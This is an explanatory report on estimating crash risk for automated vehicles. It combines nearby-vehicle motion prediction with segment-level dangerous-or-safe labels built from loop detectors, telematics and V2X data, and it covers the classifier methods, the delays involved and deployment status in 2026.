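# Crash risk assessment for automated vehicles using shared traffic data and dangerous-or-safe classification

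## Two ways of judging the risk of a collision

In automated driving, crash risk assessment means estimating how likely a collision is in the next moments or minutes, so that the vehicle can slow down, leave a larger gap or choose another route in time. An automated vehicle bases most of this estimate on its own cameras, radar and laser scanners. Researchers have also worked on using averages over all the traffic on a stretch of road, which a computer program labels dangerous or safe.

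Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling in the middle lane of a motorway at 100 km/h. The car in front is 60 m away and holding the same speed, the neighbouring lanes are clear, and the radar and cameras detect nothing that requires braking. Half a kilometre ahead, beyond the range of those sensors, detectors in the road surface show that average speed has dropped over the past few minutes and that speeds now vary widely. Collisions often follow traffic of this kind. *Real-time crash prediction models*, a review by Hossain, Abdel-Aty and colleagues of 78 studies from 2003 to 2018, cites an earlier survey in which variation in speed was the most significant of the traffic and weather factors linked to crashes. It can therefore be correct to rate the risk to the automated vehicle (called the ego vehicle in this field) as low from each nearby car but raised on the road ahead.

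### Where risk assessment sits in driving

Driving decisions fall into three levels. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (2006), a paper on simulating human drivers, traces this division to work by Michon in 1985. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip, especially the route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake or whether a gap is wide enough to enter. At the operational level, the human or automated driver steers and brakes from moment to moment.

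Regulators have adopted the same vocabulary. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, originally gave time scales for the two lower levels, with milliseconds for operational functions and seconds for tactical ones. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), replaced the time scales with descriptions. Operational functions now include small corrections of steering and speed and immediate reactions to avoid a crash, while tactical functions include choosing a proper speed and deciding when to begin a manoeuvre. The distinction matters here because a traffic label that stays the same for 30 seconds or 5 minutes is far too slow to trigger an emergency stop, though it can reasonably influence speed, following distance, lane and route.

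Katrakazas, Quddus and Chen, in *A new integrated collision risk assessment methodology for autonomous vehicles*, describe an autonomous vehicle's work as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The vehicle builds a picture of its surroundings from raw measurements, chooses what to do, and moves accordingly. Risk assessment comes between sensing and planning. It uses the positions and speeds of nearby objects to estimate danger, and the planner uses that estimate to compare possible paths. According to Katrakazas and colleagues, planning remains difficult because the sensors may miss something and no programmer can provide for every situation the vehicle will meet.

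### Predicting the motion of individual vehicles

Robotics researchers concentrate on vehicle-level risk, the risk that a particular nearby vehicle poses to the ego vehicle. According to *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014), a program usually predicts the possible future paths of every moving object in the scene, then checks pairs of paths for collisions. A simple version returns yes or no, while a more elaborate one weighs many possible paths and returns a probability. Both results depend on the motion model used to predict the paths, and Lefèvre and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model.

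A physics-based model predicts a vehicle's path by applying the laws of mechanics to its current motion. The simplest version assumes the vehicle will travel in a straight line at constant speed; others hold the acceleration or the rate of turn constant. Since sensors measure position and speed imperfectly, many programs add a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the vehicle's next state and correcting the prediction with the next measurement. Repeating the prediction step alone gives a future path with a margin of uncertainty. These predictions are quick to compute, but Lefèvre and colleagues consider them reliable for less than a second ahead, because the model doesn't represent a driver who is about to slow down for a turn.

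Manoeuvre-based models also account for the driver's intention. The program first estimates whether the driver intends to keep to the lane, change lanes or turn, using clues such as speed, lane position and turn signals, and then predicts a path that fits. Some programs match the path so far against typical paths from the same place, which limits them to junctions of a similar shape. Others classify the intention directly and transfer more easily to new roads. Manoeuvre-based predictions stay accurate for longer than purely physical ones, but they assume that each driver ignores everyone else on the road.

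Interaction-aware models do not make that assumption. Katrakazas and colleagues give the example of an ego vehicle in the middle lane when a car on its left begins to move into its lane. The ego vehicle could slow down or move to the right, but slowing down is the more probable response if another vehicle is in the right-hand lane. Most of these models are dynamic Bayesian networks, probability models in which hidden variables, such as a driver's intention, and observed variables, such as measured speed, depend on one another and on their values at the previous time step.

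These models need a lot of computation because the number of pairs of vehicles grows quickly. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. In 2014 Lefèvre and colleagues judged that working out all the potential trajectories this way was too slow for real-time use. Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmàn (2013), in *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*, avoided the problem by estimating what drivers intend and looking for conflicts between those intentions, without predicting paths. Computers have become faster since then, and neural networks trained on recorded driving now do much of the prediction, so the 2014 judgment about speed is dated, but the three sets of assumptions are still a useful way to sort the methods.

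The calculation also includes only what the sensors have detected, a limit that faster computers do not remove. It leaves out a car hidden behind a lorry or a queue beyond radar range. Katrakazas and colleagues add that researchers often assume perfect sensing, or radio links between vehicles, when they build these models.

### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

The most common measure of danger between two road users is time to collision (TTC), the time until they collide if neither changes speed or direction. When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 30 m gap that closes at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 3 s. The European Commission's regulation uses the same rule and adds another for crossing paths, which divides the distance to the other road user's line of movement by the ego vehicle's own speed.

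For motion in two dimensions Katrakazas and colleagues use the relative position Δp and the relative velocity Δv of the two vehicles:

TTC = (Δp · Δv) / (Δv · Δv)

with the signs arranged so that closing vehicles get a positive value. Strictly speaking, this is the time until the vehicles are closest to each other, which need not be a collision. The formula therefore has a companion for the distance between them at that moment:

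δ = √(Δp · Δp − TTC × (Δp · Δv))

If a car is 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side, and the ego vehicle is catching up at 10 m/s, TTC is again 3 s. But δ is 4 m, so the ego vehicle passes the car in the next lane.

An automatic braking system can compare TTC with the time the vehicle needs to stop. Lefèvre and colleagues point out that a system that warns a human driver must also allow for the driver's reaction time. As the motorway example shows, TTC can miss the danger of a short gap. If the car ahead holds the same speed as the ego vehicle, the gap never closes and TTC is infinite, however short the gap is.

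Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. If a turning car clears a spot on the crossing and a cyclist arrives there 1.2 s later, the PET is 1.2 s. Unlike TTC, PET involves no forecast. An observer can calculate it only once the second road user has arrived, so it suits counting near misses afterwards but is of little use for deciding whether to brake. Engineers who study junctions on video commonly use both measures, according to *Breaking down video based conflict monitoring*, a guide by the consultancy Kittelson.

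A threshold on such a measure defines a traffic conflict, or near miss. In simulated motorway traffic, for example, Katrakazas and colleagues counted a conflict when TTC was below 1.3 s and PET below 1 s. Researchers choose the cut-off, and a different choice gives a different number of conflicts from the same traffic.

### Predicting danger from averages over traffic

Traffic engineers estimate segment-level risk, the risk that a collision happens on a given road segment in the next few minutes. The segments are short; Katrakazas and colleagues use 300 to 500 m. The input is aggregated traffic data, which are averages over many vehicles on the segment during a fixed period, typically 30 seconds to 5 minutes. The usual quantities are speed, flow (how many vehicles pass) and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over a road detector).

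To find out which conditions are dangerous, researchers compare measurements taken just before recorded collisions with measurements from the same place and a similar time when traffic was normal. They label conditions that resemble those before the collisions "collision-prone". This work was meant for road operators, who can respond to a warning by lowering a variable speed limit, holding vehicles back on a slip road or putting a message on an overhead sign. Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prediction leave 5 to 15 minutes for such a measure to take effect.

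Averages cannot show which vehicle is the problem. An average speed of 90 km/h can occur in orderly traffic or in traffic with one driver weaving through it, and every vehicle on the segment gets the same label for the whole period. The label is also relative, because collision-prone traffic carries a higher risk than other traffic but usually passes without a collision.

The two traditions have complementary strengths, so Katrakazas and colleagues combined them in 2019 in a model that uses the segment's label to adjust the estimate of danger from nearby vehicles. Whether the adjustment helps depends heavily on how often the label is right.

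### Right and wrong labels

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases under two labels. The invented figures below show how one might label 1,000 observations of a road segment, 100 of which are truly dangerous. In practice, "truly dangerous" means that a collision or a traffic conflict followed, since nobody can observe danger directly.

| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
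| Truly dangerous | 80 (correct) | 20 (missed danger) | 100 |
| Truly safe | 90 (false alarm) | 810 (correct) | 900 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly dangerous cases that the classifier labels dangerous, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe cases that it labels safe, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of truly safe cases that it labels dangerous, here 90 out of 900, or 10%, and always equals one minus specificity.

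Precision is the share of cases labelled dangerous that were actually dangerous. Here it is 80 out of 170, or 47%. A vehicle that slowed down at every warning would therefore do so needlessly more than half the time, even with this fairly good classifier, and precision falls further as dangerous cases become rarer.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, which here is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. It is the easiest figure to misread, because a program that labelled everything safe would reach 90% on the same data without ever giving a warning.

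Katrakazas and colleagues give the standard formulas for accuracy, recall and specificity, but they swap the descriptions of false positives and false negatives. A reader who applied the recall formula using these descriptions would calculate precision instead.

Many classifiers give each case a score and label it "dangerous" if the score is above a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as that threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

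Hossain and colleagues want developers to publish the whole curve because choosing a threshold is a policy decision. One road authority may accept many false alarms to prevent severe crashes, while another may want to intervene only when the risk is high.

### Prediction, detection and the long-run record

Predicting a collision is easily confused with detecting one. Detection systems look for signs that a crash or breakdown has already happened, such as a queue building up behind a blocked lane. Hossain and colleagues note that the two tasks are similar because both use detailed sensor data, run in real time and choose between two answers. Detection is already a commercial technology, and it is the easier task because a blocked lane clearly changes speed and occupancy, while the conditions before a collision may differ only slightly from ordinary heavy traffic.

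Inaccurate crash times can turn prediction into detection without anyone noticing. If the reported time of a crash is three minutes late, the measurements from just before that time include the slowdown the crash caused, and a classifier trained on them learns to recognise crashes that have already occurred. Many researchers whose work Hossain and colleagues reviewed therefore left out the last five minutes before the reported time and used the five minutes before that.

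A location can also be rated by its long-run crash record. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes the usual practice in the United States, which is to track police-reported crashes at a site over time. Crashes are infrequent and random, so a bad design can take a long time to show up in the record. These ratings identify places where many crashes happen, whereas a real-time prediction estimates the chance of a crash at one place in the next few minutes. The risk at a given moment may be higher or lower than the location's record suggests. For example, a stretch of motorway with a clean record may be collision-prone for ten minutes on a Friday afternoon. A vehicle can store long-run ratings in its map, but it has to receive real-time labels quickly because they are out of date within minutes.

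## How information about surrounding traffic is collected and shared

The age of a label when it reaches the vehicle depends on the equipment that measured the traffic and on every later step. Fixed detectors count all the traffic at one point on the road. Phones and cars that report their positions cover the stretches between detectors, but only for a small share of vehicles. V2X, radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks, can carry averages, individual positions and warnings to an automated vehicle.

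### Detectors in and beside the road

An inductive loop is a coil of wire set into a slot in the surface of a lane. A small alternating current runs through it. The metal body of a passing vehicle changes the coil's inductance, and a roadside unit records the loop as occupied until the vehicle has gone. A single loop can therefore count vehicles and measure how long each one spends over it, but it can't measure speed directly. To measure speed, engineers install two loops a short distance apart. If the loops are 4 m apart and a car reaches the second 0.16 s after the first, the car is travelling at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h.

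Microwave detectors are mounted above the lanes or on a pole beside the road. They send out a radio beam and pick up its reflections. Some calculate speed from the change in the frequency of the reflected wave. Others measure the distance to each vehicle, which identifies its lane, so one roadside detector can cover several lanes. A tall lorry in the near lane can block the beam from reaching a car on its far side.

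Neither type measures traffic between detectors. If a car stops halfway between two detectors, the slowdown has to spread back to the upstream one before it appears in the averages. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Lane-Level Crash Detection on Freeways Using Sparse Telematics Data* that methods based on averages therefore tend to detect crashes late and cannot identify which lane they are in.

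### From vehicle passages to averages

In a hypothetical example, five vehicles cross a pair of loops in one lane during a 30-second period. Each loop is 2 m long, so a vehicle occupies it for as long as it takes to travel its own length plus 2 m.

| Vehicle | Length | Speed | Time over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 m | 108 km/h | 0.20 s |
| Car | 4 m | 90 km/h | 0.24 s |
| Lorry | 16 m | 72 km/h | 0.90 s |
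| Car | 4 m | 72 km/h | 0.30 s |
| Car | 4 m | 54 km/h | 0.40 s |

The speeds add up to 396, so the mean speed is 79.2 km/h. The usual measure of speed variation is the standard deviation. The squared differences from the mean add up to 1,684.8, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of vehicles) and taking the square root gives 20.5 km/h. Flow is five vehicles in 30 seconds, or 600 an hour. Vehicles occupied the loop for 2.04 of the 30 seconds, so occupancy is 6.8%.

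All four results would be the same whether the car doing 108 km/h was right behind the one doing 54 km/h or twenty seconds away from it.

A single loop would have given a much less accurate speed. Its software has to use an assumed vehicle length, and if that were 4 m for all five vehicles, it would divide 30 m of travel by 2.04 s and report 53 km/h. The lorry accounts for about 22 km/h of the 26 km/h error. The rest is because slower vehicles spend longer over the loop and so have more weight in the result.

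Averages over short periods are noisy because few vehicles pass. If five vehicles pass in 30 seconds and their speeds have a standard deviation of 20.5 km/h, the mean speed is uncertain by about 9 km/h (20.5 divided by the square root of 5). Over 5 minutes at the same flow, 50 vehicles pass and the uncertainty falls to about 3 km/h. The actual improvement is somewhat smaller because vehicles that follow one another tend to drive at similar speeds. Flow measurements are also noisier over short periods, since one extra vehicle raises the measured flow by 120 vehicles per hour over 30 seconds but by only 12 over 5 minutes.

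Long averaging periods mix old conditions with new. If traffic runs at 100 km/h for four minutes and drops to 40 km/h in the fifth, with the same number of vehicles each minute, the 5-minute mean is 88 km/h. That looks like slightly busy traffic, but a vehicle arriving at the end of that period would meet traffic moving at 40 km/h.

### Positions reported by phones and cars

Many cars and phones send their GPS position and speed to a company that collects them. Engineers call the records from cars telematics data. These records follow individual vehicles along the road between detectors, but they are sparse. According to Liang and colleagues, most providers transmit a position every three to five seconds, and only about 5 to 7% of vehicles appear in the data. At that rate, a car traveling at 120 km/h covers at least 100 m between transmissions.

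At the flow in the example, a 6% sample would average one vehicle per lane every 100 seconds, and about three-quarters of 30-second periods would contain none. A sample also cannot give flow or occupancy directly, because both require a count of every vehicle.

Liang and colleagues tested whether such sparse data could locate crashes on freeways in Wisconsin. They used one week of records from January 2024, one from August 2024, and official crash reports. They divided each lane into 10 m cells and used seven days of driving to calculate which cell a vehicle usually reached three seconds later. Their program then scored new records for unusual moves between cells, low speed and lane changes. Lane changes had the greatest weight because drivers swerve around a blocked lane. Scores accumulated in each cell until a vehicle drove through it, which showed that the way was clear. The program issued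 an alert when a cell's total reached 30.

The program detected 62 of 83 crashes (75% recall) and raised 3 false alarms in 491 cases without a crash (a 0.6% false alarm rate). Most of the crashes it missed were minor and barely disturbed the traffic. In one, a vehicle pulled onto the hard shoulder and caught fire while other drivers kept driving normally.

These are good results for such sparse data, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the alert threshold using the August data and then included August cases in the final test. Crashes also made up one case in seven, far more than on a real road. At the same false alarm rate, 10,000 crash-free cases would produce about 61 false alarms. Only three false alarms were observed, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Read literally, the published equations could also never produce an alert, because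 they clear a cell's total whenever a vehicle is in the cell, and only a vehicle in the cell can add to the total. The working program must have done something different.

The study is about detecting crashes, although its early alerts can look like predictions. In the case that Liang and colleagues describe in detail, a crash happened in Milwaukee at 06:43, and hardly any reporting vehicles passed during the next two minutes. Slowing and lane changes appeared in the data at 06:45:29, and the alert followed at 06:45:41, nearly three minutes after the crash but 1.2 minutes before the official report. According to the abstract, 13% of crashes were detected more than three minutes before the recorded crash time, while the conclusion refers to the official report time. Since the program looks for drivers avoiding an obstruction, these early detections more likely reflect late entries in the crash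 reports than prediction. An automated vehicle approaching the scene would still benefit from such an alert as a hazard warning, but the alert does not estimate segment-level risk.

### What V2X messages carry

European standards define three relevant message types. Vehicles broadcast cooperative awareness messages at short, regular intervals to share their own position, speed and heading. The United States equivalent is the Basic Safety Message. A collective perception message lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, with the position, velocity and type of each. The sender can be a car or a roadside camera, so the message can include vehicles and pedestrians that have no radio. A vehicle or roadside unit sends a decentralized environmental notification message when there is a hazard to report, such as roadworks.

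*Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (Khoshkdahan, Arockiasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test in Rotterdam, at a junction where drivers leaving a side road could not see traffic on the main road. Two cameras on a pole monitored the main road and sent collective perception messages to a humanoid robot, which held vehicles back when something was approaching. In four hours the cameras recorded 798 vehicles and first detected them at an average distance of 110 m. Only one car, supplied for the test, sent its own V2X messages.

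The robot received a message from that car every 0.50 s on average. The camera messages took 1.30 s to arrive, and a car at 80 km/h travels 29 m in that time, so a receiver has to project each reported object's position forward along its path before using it. Range was also limited. A roadworks warning reached the robot 134 m from the transmitter, but the test car, about 220 m away, received it only after the robot repeated it.

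A segment's label does not need this precision, because an error of a few metres would make no difference. A roadside unit could send the label as a hazard warning, or a traffic centre could send it over the mobile network.

### The shared dynamic map

A dynamic map is a shared database, held on roadside or network computers, that combines these messages once for all nearby vehicles. Without it, each vehicle would repeat the same work with a different subset of the data. The map usually has four layers. The lowest holds the road layout, the second holds roadside features such as signs, the third holds temporary conditions such as roadworks and congestion, and the top holds moving vehicles and pedestrians. A segment's label would belong in the third layer.

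Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, describe how such a map works. Computers near the road process sensor data and detect objects in their own area, while more distant cloud computers combine data from wider regions. The database keeps current records in memory and processes new ones as they arrive. In their simulation, the driving software queries the database for objects in the vehicle's lane and inside the junction ahead. It merges the results with the output of the vehicle's own cameras and laser scanner, and the path planner uses the combined data. The map reduced collisions at simulated blind junctions, but the simulation did not include network delay or lost messages.

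The vehicle then has to reconcile sources that update at very different rates. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats V2X messages, feeds from traffic control centres and beacons at roadworks as one part of a continuously updated description of the driving situation. Other parts cover nearby road users, weather, traffic rules, the fixed map and the vehicle itself. Software aligns the inputs in time and gives more weight to the better ones.

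Object-level data and aggregated traffic data reveal different dangers. With individual positions, a vehicle can learn of a pedestrian behind a parked van. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of hard braking several cars ahead and an unsafe manoeuvre in the next lane. Averages can show widely varying speeds, stop-and-go waves or a queue growing beyond the next bend, even when no single vehicle is doing anything wrong. A computer can calculate averages from a full set of individual positions but cannot recover the positions from the averages. When only a few vehicles are equipped, averages calculated from their positions are unreliable, so a road with V2X still needs its detectors.

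### Adding up the delay

When traffic changes during an averaging period, no average includes the change until the period ends. The detector data must then reach a computer, which classifies the segment and sends out the label. The table shows the longest delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start of a period. This delay includes an assumed 5 s for collecting the data and classifying the segment, and 1.3 s for sending the label, based on the time camera messages took in Rotterdam.

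| | 30-second averages | 5-minute averages |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the period to end | 30 s | 300 s |
| Collect and classify | 5 s | 5 s |
| Send to the vehicle | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Total | 36.3 s | 306.3 s |
| Distance driven at 100 km/h | 1.0 km | 8.5 km |

The averaging period accounts for most of the delay in both columns, so a faster radio would reduce it only slightly. Each label also stays in force until the next one replaces it, so just before it is replaced, a 5-minute label is based partly on measurements more than ten minutes old.

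A vehicle at 100 km/h crosses a 500 m segment in 18 s, which is less than the delay for even the 30-second label. It needs labels for segments well ahead, and these are useful only if the conditions last until it arrives. Congestion often lasts that long, but a brief disturbance may not. Software can recalculate a 5-minute average every 30 seconds so that a change starts to show much sooner, although four and a half minutes of older traffic data still dilute it at first.

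### Missing, late and false data

A loop detector that has stopped working reports no vehicles, just as a working one does on an empty road. A detector stuck in the occupied state reports 100% occupancy and no flow. Software can reject impossible combinations like this one and compare neighbouring detectors, since vehicles that pass one should soon reach the next unless there is an exit between them. Filling a gap with the usual value for that time of day is riskier because it hides the unusual conditions the classifier is meant to detect. When data are missing, the vehicle should treat the segment's risk as unknown rather than safe, since a broken detector would otherwise make the road look safer than it is.

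A shortage of equipped vehicles limits V2X more than it limits fixed detectors. If 4% of vehicles have a radio, both vehicles will have one in about one of every 600 randomly chosen pairs. Roadside cameras that send collective perception messages help a great deal, because only the receiving vehicle then needs a radio.

Telematics records may come mainly from newer cars or company fleets, whose drivers may not behave like everyone else. Collecting more records from the same kinds of vehicles would not correct this bias. For example, if most of the reporting vehicles were lorries with speed limiters, the measured mean speed would be too low and the measured variation in speed too small.

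Zhang and colleagues list delay, lost data, poor time synchronisation and position errors among the conditions that determine whether shared information is usable. If two clocks disagree by half a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s appears 15 m from its true position. A sideways error of one lane width, about 3.7 m on American freeways, makes it appear in the wrong lane. Errors of this size can ruin an estimate of a single vehicle's risk but barely change an average over 500 m of road.

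False messages are harder to handle because a digital signature only confirms that a message came from a unit with valid credentials, and a faulty or compromised unit can still sign false content. Receivers therefore also need to check whether a message is plausible, for instance by comparing it with their own sensor data or with other messages. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) calls this misbehavior detection, and its *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026) announced tests of it on equipment from several vendors in June 2026.

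### What is in use in 2026

The United States is replacing DSRC, a radio standard related to Wi-Fi, with C-V2X, which is based on mobile phone technology. A radio built for one standard cannot receive signals from the other. The FCC, the US communications regulator, allows DSRC roadside units to operate only until 14 December 2026.

Federal money supports three large C-V2X sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each must show that its system works before it receives funds for the next phase. The Texas and Utah sites held their demonstrations in July and August 2026, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), and Arizona's was due later in the year. The Texas and Utah demonstrations included priority at signals for emergency vehicles, warnings about drivers running red lights, and protection for pedestrians and cyclists. None of the functions USDOT lists rates the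 danger of a motorway segment from traffic averages.

A 2025 USDOT presentation lists 750 roadside units at the Arizona site, 100 of them virtual, and 400 units in fleet vehicles, which RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* identifies as public transport, emergency and freight vehicles. USDOT has published a prototype national map of deployments but is still checking the data. Under its 2024 national plan, USDOT aims to cover 20% of the National Highway System by 2028, 50% by 2031 and all of it by 2036, according to Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways*. The same article reports that USDOT acknowledges in the plan that public agencies lack money to install and run the equipment and that deployment relies on manufacturers to put radios in new vehicles.

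China has more equipment on the road. The newspaper article *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026) reports more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026 and describes pilot schemes in 20 cities. Carmakers delivered 344,000 new passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of the year, or 4.03% of the market. The share of all cars in use must be lower. In July the transport ministry published a draft national standard that would require C-V2X radios in new commercial buses and lorries, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect.

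范 reports that European policy has moved from supporting only DSRC to neutrality between DSRC and C-V2X, and that Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X for future development. The Rotterdam test still used the European version of DSRC, so roadside equipment may have to support both for some time.

It is much less clear whether automated fleets use any of this in daily service. An automated-vehicle company was among the applicants that asked the FCC in 2023 for permission to deploy C-V2X, but that does not mean the company went on to use it. In 2026, USDOT was still inviting proposals for a prototype that would combine V2X with automated driving in a manufacturer's vehicle, with up to $5 million available. In China, Li Keqiang, chief scientist of the national innovation centre for connected vehicles, expected shared road data to reach drivers through apps and dashboard displays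 during 2026 and to be linked to automated driving systems in 2027.

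## How a classifier learns to label traffic dangerous or safe

Developers train a classifier on past traffic whose outcome they know. They find recorded collisions, take detector data from the minutes before each one, and choose comparison periods that were not followed by a collision. They compute features such as mean speed from both sets of data. They then balance the few collisions against the many safe periods, train the classifier, and set the threshold above which it labels traffic dangerous.

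### Collisions and comparison periods

Researchers need an accurate place and time for each collision. Hossain and colleagues found that only three of the studies in their review took crash times from road cameras, while 33 used the times in official records. Some researchers corrected the official time by looking for a sudden drop in speed at nearby detectors. In *Convolutional neural networks with refined loss functions for the real-time crash risk analysis* (2020), Yu, Wang and colleagues used crashes on Shanghai's urban expressways and checked every crash time against video.

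Researchers must also choose which detectors to use. Upstream detectors measure traffic approaching the crash site, and downstream detectors measure traffic that has passed it. Yu and colleagues used the road section where the crash happened and the sections on either side. They divided the 30 minutes before the crash into six 5-minute slices, then computed the mean and standard deviation of speed, flow and occupancy for each slice and section, which gave 108 numbers per crash. Because the last slice runs almost up to the crash, their results don't show how well a warning would work 5 or 10 minutes ahead.

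Most researchers choose the comparison periods by matched case-control sampling. If a crash happened at 08:10 on a Tuesday, they might take data from the same detectors at 08:10 on four other Tuesdays when no crash happened nearby within an hour. Matching prevents the classifier from merely learning that a busy junction has more collisions in the rush hour. The drawback is that the classifier can't learn which places and hours are more dangerous.

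Some researchers instead take normal traffic from the same day, at least 30 minutes before the crash. The weather is then more likely to be the same, but dangerous conditions may already be developing.

Man (2022), in *Developing transferable real-time crash prediction models for highly imbalanced data*, objects that matched sampling discards most of the available safe traffic and produces a data set unlike the traffic where the classifier will be used. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Freeway real-time crash prediction using floating car data*, applied their trained classifier to all their data from two Shanghai freeways and concluded that the matched method could predict crashes well.

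### Why uneven traffic may precede collisions

Besides averages, researchers compute features that describe how uneven the traffic is, such as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the speeds of the five vehicles in the earlier loop detector example, it is 20.5 / 79.2, or 0.26. The same standard deviation at a mean speed of 40 km/h would give 0.51, which reflects that a difference of 20 km/h matters more in slow traffic.

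When speeds vary widely, vehicles close in on one another more often, and drivers have to brake or change lanes more. Each time they do, someone may react too late. Drivers are also more likely to change lanes when a neighbouring lane is moving faster, which adds to the risk.

A difference between upstream and downstream speeds can mean that fast traffic is approaching the back of a queue. If vehicles upstream travel at 100 km/h and those downstream at 40 km/h, the gap closes at 60 km/h, and a fast driver 100 m behind the last slow vehicle would reach it in 6 s. Neither speed indicates danger by itself, so researchers often include the difference as a separate feature.

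*Revisiting Classical Two-phase and Kerner Three-phase Traffic Flow Theories* (Hossain, Huda and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic before crashes on two expressway routes in Tokyo. The researchers had complete records for 620 crashes and measured how traffic jams moved for 148 of them. Before crashes, jams spread upstream faster and at more variable speeds than in normal traffic. However, the researchers chose the normal periods at random, so part of the difference may reflect crashes happening at busier times.

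Speed variation is not always the most important feature. Wang and colleagues found it second in importance, after traffic volume and ahead of average speed. Man found that flow and its standard deviation strongly influenced predictions for the M1 motorway in England. Lowering the flow and, perhaps surprisingly, making it more variable turned a predicted crash into a predicted non-crash.

All these findings are associations. If a badly designed slip road causes both uneven speeds and collisions, evening out the speeds may not prevent the collisions. A classifier can still use uneven speeds to warn of danger, as long as the association persists.

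### Matched case-control logistic regression

According to Hossain and colleagues, Abdel-Aty and others introduced matched case-control sampling to this field in 2004, and many researchers followed them. The usual companion to it is logistic regression, which gives each observation a score:

s = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a feature and each β is a weight that the program learns. The score is related to the probability p of a crash by

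ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a crash. The constant α is different for each matched set and stands for everything its members share, such as the road layout and the time of day.

Training uses one matched set at a time. Given that exactly one observation in the set came before a crash, the model's probability that it was the actual one is

P = e^s₀ / (e^s₀ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₘ)

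where s₀ is the score of the crash observation and s₁ to sₘ are the scores of the m normal ones. The constant α cancels out because it is the same in every term. The program searches for the weights that make the product of these probabilities, over all matched sets, as large as possible.

In a made-up example, the program might try a weight of 0.10 for the standard deviation of speed and 0.04 for the drop in mean speed from upstream to downstream, both measured in km/h.

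| Observation | Standard deviation | Speed drop | Score s | e^s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 18 | 25 | 2.8 | 16.4 |
| Normal 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Normal 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Normal 3 | 12 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Normal 4 | 9 | 5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The last column adds up to 29.5, so P is 16.4 / 29.5, or 56%. With both weights at zero, P would be 20%, the same as guessing, so these weights explain this set better.

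Suppose the program keeps these weights and new traffic on the segment has a standard deviation of 15 km/h and a speed drop of 20 km/h. This traffic scores 2.3, and the average of the four normal observations scores 1.175. The difference is 1.125, and e^1.125 is about 3.1, so the odds of a crash are about three times those in normal traffic at that place and time. If the developers set the threshold at twice the normal odds, the program labels the segment "dangerous". The method does not estimate α, so it cannot give the actual probability of a crash.

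An engineer can easily interpret the weights. Here, each extra 1 km/h in the standard deviation of speed multiplies the odds by e^0.10, an increase of about 10.5%. But the model applies the same percentage increase whether speeds are nearly uniform or already vary widely. Speed, flow and occupancy also tend to change together, and Hossain and colleagues point out that regression models usually drop most of these overlapping features, which hides part of the explanation.

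### Other classifiers

With k-nearest neighbours, the program stores past cases and finds the k that most resemble current traffic. If k is five and four of those cases preceded crashes, it labels the segment dangerous. Developers must first put the features on a common scale, or a feature with large values, such as vehicles per hour, dominates the comparison.

A support vector machine draws a boundary between dangerous and safe cases, leaving the widest possible gap on both sides. The cases closest to the boundary determine its position. A function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve, so the classifier can, for instance, label a middle range of occupancy dangerous and the ranges above and below it safe.

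A decision tree classifies traffic through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether mean speed is below 60 km/h and, if so, whether the standard deviation of speed is above 15 km/h. A single tree can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. Ensembles reduce this problem by combining many trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random selection of cases and features, and the program averages their predictions. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

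Recurrent networks process the time slices in order and carry a summary of earlier slices forward. They can therefore distinguish traffic that has slowed from 100 to 60 km/h from traffic that has sped up from 40 to 60. The other methods can use this information only if developers supply earlier slices as extra features. Wang and colleagues used a recurrent network that processes the sequence in both directions and added an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each part of the sequence. Both additions improved the results significantly.

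Yu and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across a grid of road sections and time slices, much as image-recognition networks scan a picture for edges. With equal numbers of crashes and non-crashes, its AUC was 0.931, only slightly better than the 0.924 of an ordinary neural network with a simpler design.

### Too few collisions

Man's main data set covers the M1 between junctions 1 and 30 in 2017. It contains 257 crash cases and 10 million non-crash cases, about one crash for every 39,000 non-crash cases. A classifier that labelled every case safe would be 99.997% accurate. Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards doing this, because errors on the few crashes hardly affect the total error.

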